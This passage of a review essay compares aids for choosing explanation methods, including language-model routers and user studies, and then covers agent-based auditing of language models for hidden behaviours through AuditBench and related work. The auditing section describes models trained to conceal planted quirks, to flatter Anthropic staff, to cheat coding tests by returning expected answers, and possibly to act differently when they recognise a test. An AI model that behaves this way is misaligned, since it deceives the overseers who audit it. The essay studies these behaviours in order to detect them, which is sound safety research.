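| E | All available techniques | SHAP, counterfactuals, similar past cases |
| E*(ω) | The techniques that would resolve this uncertainty | Counterfactuals |
| q | The question in the user's words | "Why was I refused?" |
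| ê | The chosen technique | SHAP |

The premise about translation skill is an empirical claim that Vlases and Morrison do not test. They suggest that future studies examine whether users' choices are unreliable. The premise about interfaces would not hold for a dashboard that labeled its tabs with ordinary questions.

Vlases and Morrison propose having a language model do the translating. Their example is a medical imaging interface with four explanation tools, each run by its own AI agent. In "Smart" mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the user's question and passes it to the most suitable agent. Users who already know which technique they want can select it directly. The interface is an untested design example, and they leave a comparison with the same tools without automatic routing to future work.

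The paper describes the router as a function from L, the set of everything a user might say, to the adequate set E*(ω). But the router receives only the question q, and the paper notes that two users can ask the same question for different reasons. A function of q alone would give both users the same technique, which could be wrong for one of them. The paper suggests that the program could ask about the user's goal before choosing.

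### The XAI Question Bank

A router needs a record of which questions each technique can answer. Vlases and Morrison propose using the XAI Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller introduced in *Questioning the AI* (2020). The three IBM researchers first worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM about what users ask. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the bank's nine categories. The researchers discarded 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and used the rest to extend the bank.

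*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) matched the categories to techniques. The loan questions below are made-up examples.

| Category | Example | Suggested techniques |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model judge applicants? | Global feature importance, partial dependence plots, rules |
| Why | Why did it reject this applicant? | SHAP, LIME, Anchors, similar past cases |
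| Why not | Why did it not approve this applicant? | Features whose change would alter the decision, typical approved cases |
| How to be that | What would lead to approval? | Counterfactuals |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the decision? | Anchors |
| What if | What if the income were higher? | Partial dependence plots, ALE, an interactive what-if tool |
| Performance | How often is the model right? | Accuracy and similar measures |
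| Data | Whose records did it learn from? | Documentation of the data |
| Output | What should the bank do with the score? | Documentation of the model |

According to a note under their guide, readers should treat it as a suggestion and work with data scientists on the final choice. A router that applied the table automatically would skip that consultation.

The original interviews were with designers, who could only report what they thought users wanted. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the bank with users in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while using an image-search program, and three of the researchers then matched the remarks to the bank's 49 questions. They had to add 11 questions, including who is responsible for the system and what a particular button does. No explanation method answers those, so a router also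 has to detect when none of its tools will help.

The researchers found some of the bank's questions hard to tell apart. For example, the same remark often fitted both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Confusing these two is harmless because both are about the whole model and call for the same techniques, but confusing two categories would matter more.

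Vlases and Morrison cite this finding to support their premise that users translate unreliably. But it was the researchers who had trouble, not the art historians, and they were sorting remarks into question types, which is the task the router performs. The finding is therefore at least as much a reason to doubt the router as evidence that users translate unreliably.

### Two meanings of "Why was I refused?"

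Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a score of 65 and approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The model is linear, so each feature adds or subtracts points independently. Compared with the average, one applicant loses 14 points for a short credit history, loses 6 for a high card balance and gains 2 for income. The score is 65 − 14 − 6 + 2 = 47, so the bank refuses the loan.

If the applicant asks "Why was I refused?", an attribution method shows that credit history counted most against them. A counterfactual method, limited to things the applicant can change soon, shows that paying off half of the excess card balance would reduce the penalty for that balance from 6 points to 3 and raise the score to 50, which is enough for approval.

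The right answer depends on why the applicant is asking. An applicant who plans to reapply needs the counterfactual. One who suspects that the bank has mixed up their records needs the attribution, because the 14 points would lead them to the credit history. The counterfactual mentions only the card balance, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

The question bank does not settle which method to use. The 2020 paper matches "Why" mainly with attribution scores, rules and similar cases, but also with counterfactuals in some situations. Liao and colleagues call this mapping "perhaps over-simplified". They also observed that people tend to ask why after a surprise, and often mean "why not what I expected?" So the applicant may be asking "Why was I not approved?", which belongs in a different row of the 2021 guide.

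In the 2021 design process, designers address this by asking users why they would ask a question and what a good answer would look like. In a hospital project on predicting emergencies, one participant asked "Why this risk?" and then explained that she wanted reasons she could address, acknowledge or use to make a change. A router given only those three words could easily return a list of factors that nobody can change.

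A router could show the user a follow-up question, much as a fixed tree like eXplego has users say whether they want to observe or change features. It could also return both explanations. That takes little extra work with two candidates, but with ten the user would again have to choose from a dashboard.

### Explanation Navigator

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found that showing people the right explanation may not be enough. They used the home-equity data from IBM's tutorial but presented it as applications for a higher credit-card limit.

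They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual and ICE curves, which show how the score changes with one feature. Participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt the score, what increasing it would do, and how the applicant could reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions, but participants rarely noticed. All nine took the shape or steepness of an ICE curve as a sign of the feature's importance, and seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important.

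The participants then got a dashboard with all three explanations and had to say which one they used for each question. They often relied on a favourite explanation even for questions it could not answer. This is the most direct evidence that users are unreliable at matching their questions to methods, though it comes from only nine people, who had already misread the explanations when shown them one at a time.

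Finally, they tried a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable method, as Vlases and Morrison recommend. It gave participants relevant information but often didn't correct the misreading. One participant read the SHAP explanation and still believed that the counterfactual showed which features were important.

Xuan and colleagues therefore added two steps. Their Explanation Navigator identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it. If it can't, the chatbot explains why before showing a more suitable one. It relies on a written description of each method's purpose, mechanism and limits, similar to the fact sheets that Sokol helped to develop in 2019.

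The researchers tested this online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. One group had only the explanation, a second also had a chatbot that only described the explanation's limits, and a third had the explanation and the full Navigator. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without a chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six questions that people answered correctly.

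| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the chatbots seem to have learned what the explanation meant, rather than just to answer "cannot tell" more often. With SHAP, accuracy on the four questions that the explanation did answer rose from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the Navigator. It would have fallen if people had only learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

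The last two columns suggest that a second explanation helps once people know why the first one falls short. But the online study had no group that got routing without the discussion of limits, because Xuan and colleagues considered the interviews sufficient on that point. It also had no group whose members chose the second explanation themselves. The results therefore support using the Navigator to teach people to read explanations, but they don't show that a language model selects methods better than its users do.

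### An assistant and a dashboard with the same methods

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) came closer to that comparison. They gave people with health-care backgrounds a chat assistant and a dashboard for the same heart-disease model. Both offered SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis. They recruited ten people but excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or of being written just for the payment. The other five answered six questions with each interface.

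The two interfaces differed most clearly when people were asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five gave the top feature for that patient. With the dashboard, which showed explanations of the patient and of the whole model side by side, all five gave the top feature for the whole model. This is a selection error in Vlases and Morrison's sense, and the assistant mostly prevented it by running the method for a single patient. This choice evidence comes from only five people and one question per interface.

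The participants also rated the assistant higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. The median difference was zero for trust and for likelihood of future use. All three people interviewed afterwards wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces.

### Better selection or easier conversation

Unlike a dashboard, an assistant like this chooses the method and lets people chat, and either difference could explain the higher ratings. People liked chatting about models before routers were very good at choosing methods. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), 82% of health-care workers considered the chat system easier to use than a dashboard. But the test questions were like "Is glucose more important than age for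 this patient?", which leaves little doubt about what kind of explanation to use.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured decisions as well as opinions. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also consult five explanation methods, which the researchers had matched to questions from the question bank. These groups used a dashboard, a chatbot with buttons, a similar chatbot that referred back to the user's own reasons, or a GPT-4 agent that accepted any question.

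| Group | Correct final decisions | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 23% |
| Chatbot with buttons and user's reasons | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. The GPT-4 agent chose the method for people, but they abandoned correct answers more often than people using the dashboard did. They were also worse at identifying the features that mattered to the AI's output, although the researchers judged this only by SHAP's ranking, which is one view of importance. The study measured outcomes, and its results don't support the idea that having a language model pick the method improves decisions.

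Users of the chatbot with buttons chose from questions such as which features most influenced the prediction, and a fixed rule ran the matching method. They didn't need to know the name of any technique, and they did at least as well as the people with the GPT-4 agent. Labelling methods with the questions they answer may therefore solve much of the translation problem without a language model.

None of these studies ran the experiment needed to separate the effect of choosing the method from the effect of having a conversation. In that experiment, everyone would use the same chatbot. The language model would choose the method for one group, users in a second group would choose from a menu of questions, and a third group would always get SHAP. Independent experts would decide beforehand which methods could answer each question.

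### When the router is wrong

Vlases and Morrison object that a conventional interface cannot detect a bad choice of method, because the program never receives the user's question. A router does receive the question, but a user who doesn't know which method answers it will probably not notice when the router runs the wrong one, particularly if the reply is fluent.

Routers have become more accurate. In 2022, the best model that Slack and colleagues tested turned 64% to 77% of requests into exactly the right command, depending on the dataset. *CoXQL* (2024), a dataset covering 31 types of request, showed that language models still did poorly when a request contained several details. In 2026, Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 requests about heart patients. The best model got both the tool and the details right for 90% of requests, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model in their user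 study, did so for 87%. Several of the six were small, fast models, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

The remaining errors were worst on requests that a person would have asked the user to clarify. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded correctly to only two of 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. When a user did not say which patient they meant, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes assumed patient 0 or 1 without saying so. A clinician could then get accurate SHAP values for the wrong patient, and faithfulness tests would not detect the mistake.

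A version of Google's Gemma 4 was a more cautious router and handled 13 of the 15 conflicting requests correctly. But when the user relied on details from earlier in the conversation, it was right only 71% of the time, compared with 95% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

To guard against made-up results, the assistant in the health-care study never shows tool output to its language model. The language model chooses the tools, and the program displays their output through fixed templates. The language model therefore cannot misreport a SHAP value, but it can still request the wrong one. The screen lists the tools the assistant ran, which helps only if the user knows what they do. When asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one participant named Gemini, the language model behind the chat. That person would have trouble telling whether a strange answer came from the prediction model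 or from Gemini.

### Routing questions about a language model's internals

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to interpreting language models. A user uploads a model and asks about it in a chat. An orchestrator language model rewrites the question, and a router picks whichever of four tools has the description most similar to the question. The orchestrator then explains the result.

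Two of the tools examine the inside of the model. BertViz visualizes attention, which is how much the model uses each word when processing another, and TransformerLens examines activity in individual layers and attention heads. A third tool answers questions from the research literature, and a fourth measures toxicity and bias in the model's output.

In the main example, a user asks how the model attends to other words when it processes "she". The router picks TransformerLens, although BertViz is designed for visualizing attention. Either tool may be adequate here, but a router that compares wording has little basis for choosing between tools with similar descriptions. Prasai and colleagues list better routing between overlapping tools as future work, and they report neither the router's accuracy nor a user study.

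The user in the example does not supply a sentence, so the orchestrator generates one about a woman going to the library. The picture shows the model's attention in that sentence, and the pattern could differ in another. A specialist would know to try several sentences, but KnowThyself is meant for people without that expertise. AI agents that audit language models also choose their own tools, but they can run further tests when a result looks doubtful, whereas KnowThyself runs more only when the user asks.

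## Choosing techniques for auditing language models

An auditor of a language model, often an AI agent, starts with only a suspicion that the model has some habit it doesn't disclose, such as favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. The auditor has to work out what the habit is, whereas users of KnowThyself already have a question when they start.

In auditing, unlike in explaining loan decisions, researchers can create cases with a known answer. In an auditing game, they train a behaviour into a model, give investigators different tools without telling them what the behaviour is, and count how often the investigators find it. This is outcome evidence because the tools are meant to find such behaviours, but it is about the techniques themselves, not about aids for choosing among them.

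Early auditing games used human investigators. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions one in which three of four teams found a planted objective. People can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the same game with every tool.

AuditBench, released in February 2026, is a set of such games. The table lists the techniques it compares. Some use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

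| Technique | What it does |
|---|---|
| *Without access to the model's internals* | |
| Plain questioning | The investigator chats with the model and can give it instructions. |
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. |
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. |
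| Petri | An automated auditor holds many staged conversations with the model, and the investigator reads summaries of the most suspicious ones. |
| *With access to the model's internals* | |
| Steering | The software adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model towards honesty, for example, and shows the altered answer beside the normal one. |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network splits the activations into features, and the software lists the active ones with a label for each. |
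| Logit lens | The software translates activations from a middle layer into the words they point to. |
| Activation oracle | A second language model describes the activations in plain language. |

### Results from 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others need a particular situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company where several of the paper's authors work, and treats everyone else normally. The four models with the same behaviour differ in how the researchers trained it in and how firmly the model resists admitting to it.

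The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them matched. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

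The agent could use prefilling, user sampling and text completion one prompt at a time. It could also use batch versions, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results together.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate | Difference from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% | |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
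| Batch user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| The same three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 points |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. Differences of a point or two could easily be chance, but the gap between the best and worst tools is far too large to be. The agent got ten guesses, which raised the success rates. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often an agent using each tool would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

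The five tools that read or alter activations did better on some types of model than on others. On the easiest type to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest type, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone. An auditor who doesn't know which type a real model resembles can't choose the best tool from these results alone.

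The averages also hide differences between behaviours. With the Petri summaries, the agent identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that use internals helped. With batch user sampling, the agent solved the case in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It succeeded because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated staff from other companies.

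Sparse autoencoders had one notable success. On one version of a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight with the autoencoder added. But the auditor found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either batch text completion or batch prefilling. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on 12 models that included this one, so the improvement may be smaller on a model they had never seen.

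### When good evidence doesn't help

The single and batch versions of text completion used the same underlying technique, but only the batch version helped, which shows how much depends on the way an agent uses a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of problem the *tool-to-agent gap*, where a tool can produce real evidence of a behaviour without making its user any more likely to identify it. They suggest three causes.

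Agents underuse tools or use them badly. The agent never tried single-prompt text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words it would probably have produced anyway, which reveals nothing. The batch versions solve this by leaving the agent less to do.

A tool can also distract the agent from a strategy that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering towards honesty was more harmful, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time following false leads.

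An agent may look at the right evidence and still not draw the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder's output included features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery.

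This is a problem for any checklist or method card that rates tools in isolation. Suppose a tool's output contains good evidence for 80% of models. If the agent calls the tool in a third of its runs and guesses correctly from that evidence half the time, the tool leads to the answer in only about 13% of runs (0.8 × 1/3 × 1/2). Using the tool may also make the agent fail in some cases that it would have solved by asking questions. A card that listed only the 80% would therefore mislead an auditor, even though the figure is accurate.

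Sheshadri and colleagues ran isolated tests of this kind themselves, because repeating full investigations for every design decision was impractical. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. They used this test to compare nine strengths of honesty steering, and chose one by balancing the amount of evidence against the coherence of the answers. The setting they chose then lowered the agent's success by 13 points. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour, so an isolated test overstates the usefulness of any tool whose output makes sense only in hindsight.

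An isolated test can still save work by ruling out tools, though it is a poor way to choose the best one. If even a judge who knows the answer finds nothing in a tool's output that points towards the behaviour, the tool is unlikely to help an agent who doesn't know the answer.

### How much depends on the test models

As with AuditBench, the results in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) depend on how the researchers trained the targets. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If only the strength of the behaviour mattered, an activation oracle would find the quirk about equally often in those models.

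The training method that made a quirk easiest to detect depended on the quirk, the detection technique and the base model. The oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average for directly trained models, but only 16.3% for models that had learned the same quirks from other models' answers. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences.

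Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each technique on many versions of a model rather than just one. They also found that the techniques generally worked best when they could compare the model with a copy from before it acquired the quirk. An auditor of a commercial model may have no such copy, so a tool's published score could greatly overstate how well it would work in that audit.

Training a model to show a behaviour can also damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that one set of published test models had lost some of their ability to chat. When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reasons, because it had been trained on one-word answers. Such damage makes plain questioning less effective, so it could make other tools look more valuable than they would be on a normal model.

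Wang and colleagues also built 163 models with a medical bias related to gender, age or race, and had an agent look for it. Using a tool took up two of the agent's 15 turns, so an unhelpful tool left it less time for other work. Steering, autoencoders and a method related to the logit lens all helped on the models with a racial bias, but steering lowered the agent's average score on the models with an age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

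Without any of these tools, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). An auditor can learn a lot about such a model just by reading what it writes.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

All of these games use planted behaviours, and the tools may work differently on behaviours that were not planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* on behaviours they found in ordinary use. Nobody knows the true cause of such a behaviour in advance, so they judged an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

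In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It incorrectly answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names caused the error and renamed them a and b. The error then appeared in one of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

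The researchers automatically generated many such experiments and turned them into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. A second agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without a tool or with up to five uses of one.

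The three tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which write a free-form description of an activation without needing a question. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the predicting agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three models as the predicting agent.

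| What the agent had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with a second target model and with different limits on tool use. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. Clumsy use, the first cause of the tool-to-agent gap, therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

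The tools' output seems to lack the information the agent needs. It usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, a language-model judge found an explicit causal statement for only three of 479 true claims. The agent had to infer the cause from hints, most of which it could already get from the conversation.

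Some of the hints were misleading. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its instructions. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations as being about examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. The agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had noticed where the name came from and leaned towards the right answer.

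### Whether the planted results carry over

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that similar tools did well in earlier games because training a narrow behaviour into a model tends to leave unusual content in its activations. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. With a natural behaviour like the randomNum error, the cause is in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks unusual. A tool could therefore find planted behaviours well but be of little use on natural ones.

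The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In AuditBench, the agent has to come up with the behaviour itself, whereas in the August study it already knows the behaviour and a possible cause, and has to judge whether the cause is real. A tool could help an agent generate ideas without helping it check them.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that agents need much help thinking of possible causes. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. But the test covered only four cases, and researchers who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues accept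 that tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations or for finding the quirk of a specially trained model.

The study has other limits. It tested only tools that read activations, and excluded steering because altering the model comes close to running the experiment the agent is supposed to predict. It also kept only behaviours with a fairly clear cause, which anyone who can query the model could test by editing the prompt. Auditors most want internal tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those harder questions, but they did not test them directly.

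In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues repeat the negative finding. They write that current tools such as activation oracles "do not provide clear gains" to agents that investigate models. Their only source is the August study, so the review doesn't independently confirm it. The AuditBench results are only slightly more favourable, with activation oracles beating chat alone on eight of 14 behaviours.

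Barez and colleagues also warn that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and guess an explanation from it. Its answers would look like insight into the model's internals, although a careful reader of the text could have given them. To avoid this, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a paper on training such tools, recommends using tests that are hard for a monitor without access to the internals, and checking explicitly that they are hard for it.

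The review includes a table that matches methods to purposes, as the earlier selection aids do. For auditing, the table lists behavioural testing, automated auditing agents and probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) as promising, but it gives no measured gains. AuditBench did not include probes among the tools it tested. An auditor could take candidates from the table but would still have to find out which of them help.

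### Selecting by measured uplift

These experiments support a simple rule: try each candidate on the intended task, compare the result with a baseline that lacks it, and keep the tool that adds the most. A tool's uplift is

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it,

where the investigator, the time allowed and the target models are the same in both conditions. Unlike a score for faithfulness, uplift includes the effects of neglect, distraction and misreading.

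The baseline for judging an auditing tool should include the best simple method available. On the easiest models in AuditBench, the tools that use internals improved on chat alone by an average of 6.7 points. But batch text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with those models, almost 40 points more than the average for the internal tools. An auditor who compared the internal tools only with chat would conclude that they were worth having, and might never try the simpler tool that works much better. Even with a strong baseline, a tool with a low average could still be worth adding if it finds behaviours that the others miss, as Petri did.

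Applying the rule takes more work than filling in a checklist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 35.5% to 45.5% at a 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 375 runs with the tool and 375 without, by the standard formula. If each run is as long as in AuditBench, the agent writes about 19 million tokens in total. The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Repeated runs on the same model aren't independent, so the auditor would also need a good variety of models.

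Generating the August test data cost about $1.90 per investigation and $3,300 per target model, not counting the cost of running the target. Both teams have released their data and software, which makes the first comparison much cheaper for anyone with a similar task. A team could also use an isolated test to discard the weakest tools before paying for full investigations.

A measured uplift applies only to the kind of investigator tested. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool is packaged to matter less as agents become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest agent now available. A stronger agent might use the autoencoder's hint about programming problems, or it might find the cheating by asking questions, without the autoencoder. Either would change the uplift, so an auditor who switches agents would have to repeat the comparison.

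Auditors can measure uplift only on cases with known answers, and this is the hardest limit to remove. When a model may have a hidden behaviour that nobody has thought of, the auditor has to rely on uplift measured elsewhere, on planted behaviours or on natural ones simple enough to check. A tool that helps on both, and on models trained in several different ways, is a much better choice than one that has succeeded only on a single planted behaviour.

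## How the selection aids compare and what has been validated

Auditing researchers have measured how much each tool adds to an investigator's success rate, but developers have measured much less about their selection aids. In the table, "constraints" means limits such as time, law, privacy and computing power.

| Aid | What it asks about | What it recommends | People in the test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
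| Tree in IBM's AI Explainability 360 | Question | A group of methods | None | None |
| Utrecht checklist, van den Berg and colleagues | Model, data, question, audience, constraints | Nothing (the team writes in its choice) | 19, in focus groups | Usability, weak |
| eXplego, Jullum and colleagues | Question | One of 13 methods | None | None |
| Health-care guide, Markus and colleagues | Model, purpose | A class of methods | None | None |
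| Tree by Retzlaff and colleagues | Trade-offs between tools | One of six tools | 5, interviewed during development | None |
| Tree by Haas and colleagues | Task and context | A method | End users, number not in the abstract | Usability |
| Saliency cards | Nothing (they document methods) | Nothing | 9 | Usability |
| AutoXAI | Model, data, question, weights | A ranking | None | None |
| Košice ranking tool | Model, data, question, weights | A ranking | 70, who rated explanations and not the tool | Consistency |
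| XAISelector at Bosch, Reis and colleagues | Audience, constraints, ratings | A ranking of eight plots | 10 | Consistency |
| iSee | Model, data, question, audience | A sequence of methods | 6 design users and 20 role-playing end users | Usability |
| Explanation Navigator | The user's question | A more suitable explanation | 316 | Better reading of explanations |
| Health-care chat assistant | The user's question | One of three methods | 5 | Choice, on one question |
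| GPT-4 agent for loan decisions | The user's question | One of five methods | 306 | Outcome, with no improvement |

Each aid's developers tested it themselves. The two largest tests were of chatbots, and neither measured whether the chatbot picked better methods than people would have. Among the other tests of known size, one had 70 people rate explanations for the Košice tool, and the rest each had fewer than 30 people.

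### Facts about the model and judgements about the audience

Technical compatibility is easy to check. Integrated gradients can't run on a random forest, for example. AutoXAI and the Košice tool store such facts and use them to filter out incompatible techniques, but several candidates often remain. SHAP, LIME and Anchors would all run on the lending model at Floryn, where the difficulty was deciding what would help a sales officer on the phone.

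Nobody can look up the sales officer's needs in the same way. Two competent developers could interview the officer and disagree about whether a short rule or a list of scores would be better. At Bosch, the interview about needs ruled out very little.

This probably explains the pattern in the table, where the Utrecht checklist has the most questions about the audience and recommends no method, while eXplego has no questions about the audience and recommends a single method. Developers can write fixed rules for the technical questions, but for the audience they have to leave the choice to the user or collect people's ratings. iSee covers both and still recommends methods, but it finds them by looking up similar past cases, so its recommendations depend on the judgement that went into those cases.

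The aids also choose from lists of very different lengths. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* criticises AutoXAI for offering only three methods (LIME, SHAP and Protodash, which explains by example) and eXplego for offering relatively few. The Košice tool itself lists 113, but a longer list is only useful if the aid has information that distinguishes the methods.

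### Choosing with and without an aid

No test in the table is known to have randomly assigned people to choose a method with or without an aid and then judged their choices by an independent standard. The comparison of the health-care assistant with a dashboard comes closest, but it involved only five people and one question.

An experiment like this is hard to run because the researchers need to know which choice was right. They can't determine that from computed scores, since metrics for the same quality give conflicting results. Expert opinion is easier to get, but experts may share the assumptions behind the aid.

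The Utrecht group has since turned to evaluating explanations. Van den Berg and colleagues ended their white paper with a plan to study how a company can tell whether an explanation meets its employees' needs. *Checklist for evaluating the meaningfulness of AI system explanations for internal users* (Maathuis, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to do this. It is for people such as claims assessors, who have to understand a decision and explain it to a customer. A company could use the checklist to catch a bad choice of technique, but only after building the explanation.

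### Whether explanations improve decisions

All the aids are based on the premise that a method suited to the purpose gives better results than an unsuited one. If this is false, an aid would be useless even if it always picked the suited method.

The largest body of evidence on it is a meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them people did classification tasks, and each decision was either right or wrong. The effect size is the standardised mean difference:

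SMD = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy,

with a small correction for studies with few participants.

| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

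If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about five points and an effect of 0.09 is about one. The 0.52 effect is weak evidence about explanations, because the people who got them also got the AI's advice. The very small 0.09 effect isolates what the explanations add.

Even 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

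Haag also compared three types of explanation with AI advice alone:

| Type | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

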